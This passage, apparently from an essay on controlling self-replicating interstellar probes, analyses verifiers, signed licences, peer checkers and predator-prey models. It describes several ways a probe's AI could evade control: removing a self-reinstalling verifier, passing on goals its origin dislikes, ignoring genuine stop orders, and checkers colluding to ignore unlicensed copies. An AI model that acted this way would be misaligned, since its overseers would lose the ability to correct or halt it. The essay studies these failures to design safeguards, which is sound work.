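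On a probe with a self-reinstalling verifier, the controller trying to remove the verifier has that advantage. It could write a simple compiler from scratch and stop after step 1 of the test, because the intermediate compiler produced there is already free of the hidden code. Wheeler credits a similar cleaning method to a 1984 proposal by Draper.

The method is harder to apply to hardware, because the controller can't make a lathe just by writing code. It would have to get the constructor to make tools for a second workshop without triggering the hidden rule, then use that workshop to build a constructor from the edited blueprint. Wheeler also considers extending the comparison to microchips. Real chips have small defects, so two sound ones are never quite identical, and deciding whether they match might take an electron microscope and electrical tests. Finding one chip sound would provide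 little evidence about the next. Large mechanical parts are easier to examine directly, so an origin that wanted to hide its rule would do best to put it in the chips.

The origin could also use diverse double-compiling before launch to confirm that the software in the first probe matches the source code its engineers reviewed. That would strengthen step 1 of the induction. But as Wheeler stresses, a match doesn't show that the source code is sound. Programmers have held contests to write malicious code that looks innocent, so the engineers would still have to review the source code carefully.

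### Why a probe might keep the limit

Whether inspection, approved lists and hidden rules prevent unlicensed copies depends on the controller's goals. These measures would restrain a controller that never tries to get round them, but one whose goals favour unlicensed copies has centuries to search each measure for gaps.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system with goals will usually try to protect them from change, because it can expect to do less for its present goals if they are replaced. By the same argument, a probe whose goal is to keep the galaxy free of unlicensed replicators has a reason to build copies that share that goal, because a copy without it might build unlicensed replicators.

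This gives a probe a motive for step 2 of the induction, but only if it cares what its descendants do after it loses contact with them. If a probe cares only about its own conduct and has the rule "never copy without a licence", it can build a child without the rule once it receives a licence, and still be obedient. Omohundro's argument applies equally to goals the origin would dislike. A probe that ranks exploration above the licences has a reason to pass on that ranking too.

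Even a probe with the right goal may find it hard to verify that a redesigned child is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a probe acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is designing a child that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the child will do, so it might try to argue that the child will act only on a proof, that whatever the child proves is true, and that the child's actions will therefore be safe.

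The second step of this reasoning fails if the child uses the same proof system as its parent. Löb's theorem shows that if such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can already prove X. The parent therefore can't use a general trust in its own proofs to approve actions it hasn't yet proved safe. It can trust a child that uses a weaker system, but that child can trust only a still weaker one. An origin that wanted 24 generations could give the first probe a system 24 steps above the weakest and let each generation drop one step, but a fleet meant to replicate indefinitely would run out of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle but no complete solution.

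The obstacle arises only for a probe that requires proof. Exact copying under a fixed rule doesn't need a new proof in each generation, and a probe could also test a redesigned child instead of proving it safe. Zhang and colleagues describe the same choice in research on self-improving software. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Practical systems rely on measured performance instead of proof. Tests would let a probe adapt, but they would miss the same kinds of problems as the origin's tests before launch.

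### What a signature does for a willing probe

A probe designed to respect the limit still has to identify the origin's real orders. A stranger might broadcast a message saying that the origin has lifted all restrictions, or that every probe should build ten copies at the stranger's star. An obedient probe that accepted the message as genuine would start copying.

A signature prevents this deception because the probe ignores any message that fails verification. The definition of unforgeability assumes that the verification procedure always runs correctly, and a probe willing to run it satisfies that assumption. The verifier then stops outsiders from misleading the probe and no longer has to force the controller to comply. The origin could also sign additions to the list of approved blueprints, orders to stop copying, and notices that replace an old public key, all with serial numbers like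 those on licences.

When the limit depends on the builder refusing to make unchecked copies, its safety rests largely on the probe's values rather than on cryptography. If the chance of a forged signature is one in 10³⁰ and the chance that the controller's goals are flawed is 1%, the overall risk is about 1%. Making the signature a million times stronger would still leave the risk at about 1%. A century of mathematics supports the origin's confidence in the signature, but the origin has no comparable theory for showing that a controller will still care about the limit after ten thousand years.

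But a probe with good values would still need the signature. Armies authenticate orders because loyal soldiers might otherwise obey the enemy, even though a code can't prevent a mutiny. Similarly, without signatures, an outsider could misuse a willing probe by radio, without having to capture and redesign it. The signature removes almost all of that danger, but the origin must still build a controller whose goals last. Ellery reaches much the same requirement from an engineering perspective. He argues that designers must limit the harm a probe's artificial intelligence can do, and calls the result "an ethical AI".

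A signature also doesn't determine what probes should do if they stop hearing from the origin. If willing probes then stop copying, anyone who can jam the radio can stop the fleet from growing. If they keep copying because they think the origin would have wanted it, the limit on copying no longer holds. Because the probes share their software, the origin would have to settle this question before launch.

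Goal preservation makes a mistake hard to reverse. If a flaw or an outsider produces one probe that doesn't value the limit, that probe has the same reason as any other to build children that share its goals. It may also ignore an order to stop, even one with the origin's genuine signature.

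## Letting other probes check the licence

Premise 2 is that each probe checks its own licence. An origin could make this false by having probes check one another. A probe arriving at a star would have to show its licence to a probe already there, the checker, which would let it build only if the licence was valid. Although the newcomer can leave the verifier out of its own children, it can't remove the checker's.

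Having other probes check the licence would make unforgeability useful again, because a working checker at a star runs the verification procedure regardless of what the newcomer has done to its own hardware. A newcomer without a licence would have to forge one to pass.

### One encounter

No one seems to have published a procedure for such a meeting, but a standard method of proving identity over a network can be adapted. Each probe needs its own key pair, and the licence to build it has to include its public key. The parent could send the child's public key to the origin when it asks for the licence. If the parent carries licences signed in advance, it would have to sign the child's key itself, and the checker would verify both signatures.

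Suppose probe 88 arrives at a star where probe 51 is the checker:

1. Probe 51 detects the newcomer and sends it a random number that it has never used before.
2. Probe 88 replies with its licence, which includes its public key and the origin's signature.
3. Probe 88 also signs the random number with its own secret key.
4. Probe 51 verifies the licence with the origin's public key, then verifies the signed number with the public key in the licence.
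5. If both signatures are valid, probe 51 lets the newcomer mine and build. Otherwise, it denies the newcomer resources or attacks it.

Step 3 stops a newcomer from presenting a licence it overheard, because it would not have the matching secret key. Replaying a recording of an earlier reply would fail too, since the random number is new each time. The newcomer could forward the number to a licensed accomplice and pass back the answer, but the delay would reveal this. A probe one light-minute away should answer in a little over two minutes, while an accomplice four light-years away would need at least eight years.

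The procedure can't stop several probes from sharing one licence and one secret key. This problem remains unsolved because checkers at different stars can't compare records quickly. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) avoided a similar difficulty in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* by giving every simulated probe instant knowledge of the others' movements, which they admit is unrealistic.

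A valid licence also doesn't prove that the newcomer contains a verifier. If it has none, its unlicensed children would fail the check at the next star, but any that stayed in the same system would never face that check. The checker would therefore have to keep watching the newcomer after admitting it.

### What the checker must be able to do

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, predicts that advanced civilizations would allow only "controlled, slow, auditable" replication and would keep the authority to terminate each probe. If a probe ignores orders, something near it has to terminate it. A probe that checks licences therefore has to be at the star where a new probe arrives, detect the new probe, and either control something it needs or be able to destroy it. The checking probe must also keep following the origin's rules.

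Larger newcomers are easier to detect. A probe of 107,000 tons, as in Freitas's study, has about 5 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy at a tenth of the speed of light. To stop, it would have to shed as much energy as humanity uses in about 75 years, based on Ellery's figure of 20 trillion watts. A checker with a good telescope would probably notice an engine that powerful. But Ivliev's nominal probe weighs 10 kg and travels at a hundredth of the speed of light, so it has only about a billionth as much energy.

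A probe that has already stopped is harder to find. Ellery thinks that traces of asteroid mining would be difficult to tell from natural processes. Nuclear reactors built on a moon might leave unusual ratios of isotopes, but a checker would find these only after the newcomer had been at work. Nicholson and Forgan recount Freitas's argument that people have overestimated their ability to detect alien probes in the solar system. The same difficulty could help an unchecked probe avoid checkers.

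Even after detecting an unlicensed probe, a checker can't easily keep it away from a whole asteroid belt. Controlling the supply of an essential part would be much easier. If the checkers held all the microchips and released one set for each valid licence, an unlicensed probe could mine any amount of rock and still not complete a copy. The checkers would need weapons only to protect the stock of microchips.

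Without such a part, the checkers would have to destroy unlicensed probes, some of which might belong to other civilizations that had never heard of the origin. Ellery describes how a single round of the prisoner's dilemma would lead civilizations to destroy strangers on contact. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. If an origin's checkers attacked every visitor without its signature, its neighbours would have a reason to do the same.

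### Chasing an unchecked line

If there is no checker where an unchecked line begins, the origin could send licensed probes after it. Suppose the line spreads at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), and pursuers leave the same place 100 years later at 0.11c. The unchecked probes are then 10 light-years ahead, and the gap shrinks by 0.01 light-years each year. The pursuers reach the front after 1,000 years, 110 light-years from the start.

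Faster pursuers do much better, as the table shows. The table assumes that stars are five light-years apart and includes every star the unchecked line could have reached by then.

| Pursuers' speed | Years to reach the front | Distance from the start | Stars within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | Never | – | – |
| 0.11c | 1,000 | 110 light-years | About 45,000 |
| 0.12c | 500 | 60 light-years | About 7,200 |
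| 0.2c | 100 | 20 light-years | About 270 |

The pursuers also have to search the stars behind the front, since one surviving probe could start replicating again. To search 45,000 stars in a reasonable time, the pursuers would have to copy themselves, which takes licences and time.

These speeds are averages that include the stops to build new probes. Wiley estimates that probes flying at 0.1c and stopping for a few decades at each star would advance at only about 0.05c. Pursuers could therefore gain on a line of probes with equally fast engines by stopping less often. Wiley accepts that mutant probes that prey on others could catch up this way. But he argues that they would overtake their prey in only one direction while the rest kept spreading in all the others, and licensed pursuers would have the same problem.

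The head start could also be much longer than 100 years. If the line begins 1,000 light-years from the origin and only the origin has pursuers, the news takes 1,000 years to reach them. Pursuers travelling at 0.11c then need about 9,100 years to reach the place where the line began. They would catch the far side of the front about 11,000 light-years beyond that starting point, if the galaxy extended that far.

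### A checker at every star

Checkers that are already in place don't have to outrun the probes they check. A radio warning travels ten times as fast as a line of probes spreading at 0.1c, so a checker 100 light-years away would have 900 years to prepare.

The checkers don't have to catch every unchecked probe either. Suppose each one launches two children and then stops. If the checkers destroy at least half of the children before they reproduce, the line is certain to die out, even if the probes never fail for any other reason. If they destroy 90%, each unchecked probe has on average 0.2 children that reproduce, and the line has on average 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 members that ever reproduce, including the first probe. If each unchecked probe had ten children instead, the checkers would have to destroy at least 90% of them to make extinction certain.

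This calculation assumes that each child has an independent chance of getting caught, but a disguise that fools one checker will probably fool every other checker of the same design. Unchecked probes might also learn which stars have no checker and go there.

The most obvious unguarded stars are those the licensed fleet hasn't reached. An unchecked line that begins well inside the fleet's territory has to get past checkers in every direction, but one that begins at the edge can head outward into empty systems. Wiley describes how predators that arise on one side of an expanding fleet can stop it from reaching the region beyond them, which he calls a predator shadow. An unchecked line at the edge could similarly keep the origin from stationing checkers in the region beyond it. Wiley adds that predators arising at enough places around a fleet could confine it completely. Checkers could confine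 an unchecked line in the same way if they surrounded it before it spread.

To guard the edge, the origin could send checkers ahead of builders. A probe would receive a licence to build only after checkers had reported from all the neighbouring stars. At 0.1c, a checker takes 50 years to travel five light-years and its report takes five more to return, so this would add about 55 years to each step, a modest delay for a fleet that takes centuries to build each generation. Checkers without factories couldn't start unchecked lines, but they also couldn't replace themselves when they wore out, so the builders would have to supply new ones indefinitely.

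Probes that check licences can protect only the star systems they occupy. To keep a hundred billion stars free of unchecked probes, a civilization would need about a hundred billion checkers, which is the enormous fleet that Sagan and Newman feared. A civilization that wanted only a thousand probes would need some other safeguard outside the thousand systems they occupied.

### Models of probes that prey on other probes

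Nobody seems to have simulated licensed probes policing unlicensed ones. The closest studies are about probes that evolve to prey on their own kind. Wiley attributes this idea to Chyba and Hand, who argued in 2005 that such predators would keep self-replicating probes from exploring the galaxy efficiently.

Researchers have tested it with Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as sharks and fish. Let P be the number of prey and Q the number of predators. In the simplest version,

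dP/dt = rP − aPQ

dQ/dt = baPQ − mQ

The prey multiply at rate r, and each predator catches a fraction a of them per year. Each catch provides enough material for b new predators, and predators die at rate m.

The populations stop changing when P = m/(ab) and Q = r/a. For example, suppose each predator catches one in every million prey each year, ten catches provide enough material for one new predator, and one predator in a thousand dies each year. The prey population then balances at 10,000, where each predator makes one catch per century, just enough to replace losses. With fewer prey, the predators starve and the prey recover. More efficient predators would lower the balance point, but never to zero.

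Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes*, applied equations of this kind to about 500 stars connected in a network without loops. Predators arose through copying errors, could travel along the network, and could feed only on prey. He found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of prey survived. In some cases the two populations rose and fell in cycles, depending on the model's settings. Forgan told Universe Today (*Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other*) that the total number of probes could stay very high regardless of how "hungry" the predators were or how the probes moved through the galaxy.

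Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, let the predators use raw materials as well as prey, which they thought was more realistic. In their model, mutation also steadily produces new predators. The model leaves out the positions of stars, so every predator can in effect reach every prey. The original probes die out and the mutant predators multiply exponentially. If the predators cannot use raw materials, the populations again oscillate or settle down.

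The simple equations suggest why the two studies differ. If predators can also multiply at rate A by mining rock, the second equation gains a term AQ. When A is greater than m, the predators keep increasing even if they catch nothing. Eventually their number exceeds r/a. They then destroy prey faster than the prey can reproduce, so the prey decline towards zero.

Licensed checkers, like Chen, Ni and Ong's predators, wouldn't need to eat unchecked probes to survive. But the licences would fix the number of checkers, Q. An unchecked line then changes at the rate r − aQ, so it shrinks whenever there are more than r/a checkers. If unchecked probes increase by one in a thousand per year and each checker destroys one in a million of them per year, the origin needs more than 1,000 checkers. This suggests that a fixed number of checkers could do what Forgan's predators couldn't, although the calculation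 ignores distance, which his model includes.

Equations like these are also unreliable when a population is close to extinction. *Stochastic diffusion using mean-field limits to approximate master equations* explains that classic Lotka–Volterra models let numbers fall arbitrarily close to zero without producing extinction, because they leave out chance and allow fractions of an animal. Ecologists call this the attofox problem, after a rabies model in which the fox population fell to about a billionth of a billionth of a fox per square kilometre and then recovered. Chen, Ni and Ong raise the same caution. Because probes come in whole numbers, a small unchecked line could die out by chance where the equations would allow it to recover. It could also survive because the checkers missed a single probe, which would be almost zero in the equations.

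### Who checks the checkers

In the 2006 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology, Jacobstein suggests something similar to a fleet of checkers. He would deploy an "immune system" in advance to detect and deactivate dangerous replicators, modelled on the body's defences and on antivirus software. He warns that skilled attackers could compromise the system and program it to attack itself, as happens in autoimmune diseases. He recommends several layers of security and constant improvement, and expects that attackers and defenders might end up in a "predator-prey" cycle.

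Signed licences would make some attacks of this kind harder. An outsider who captured a checker would find only the origin's public key, which can't sign licences. But the outsider could replace that key with their own. The checker would then accept the outsider's probes and treat every probe with a genuine licence as an intruder. If the outsider also changed the key in the checker's blueprint, the checker's descendants would do the same. The checkers have to keep the public key unaltered, which a signature can't ensure.

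Jacobstein suggests that treaty compliance may be easier to check if the inspectors have better technology than the parties they inspect. In a self-replicating fleet, both sides would normally have the same technology. A checker is also a probe built by another probe, and its parent could have left out the instructions to challenge newcomers just as it could have left out the verifier. The origin could have checkers inspect each other, perhaps by sending decoys without licences to see whether a neighbour challenges them, but the checkers doing the inspecting could also have been built without their instructions.

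Mutual inspection would still protect well against isolated failures. Suppose three checkers watch each system, any one of them can stop an unchecked copy, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to act. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion. An attacker who captured one checker would achieve little if the other two still worked.

More checkers don't help against a flaw in the software they all share. Checkers might also find that they could all carry out their missions better by ignoring each other's unlicensed children. While most of them demand licences, a probe that stops doing so risks discovery and attack. But if most have stopped, a probe that still attacks unlicensed newcomers risks destruction, so the same mutual pressure would help keep the limit from coming back.
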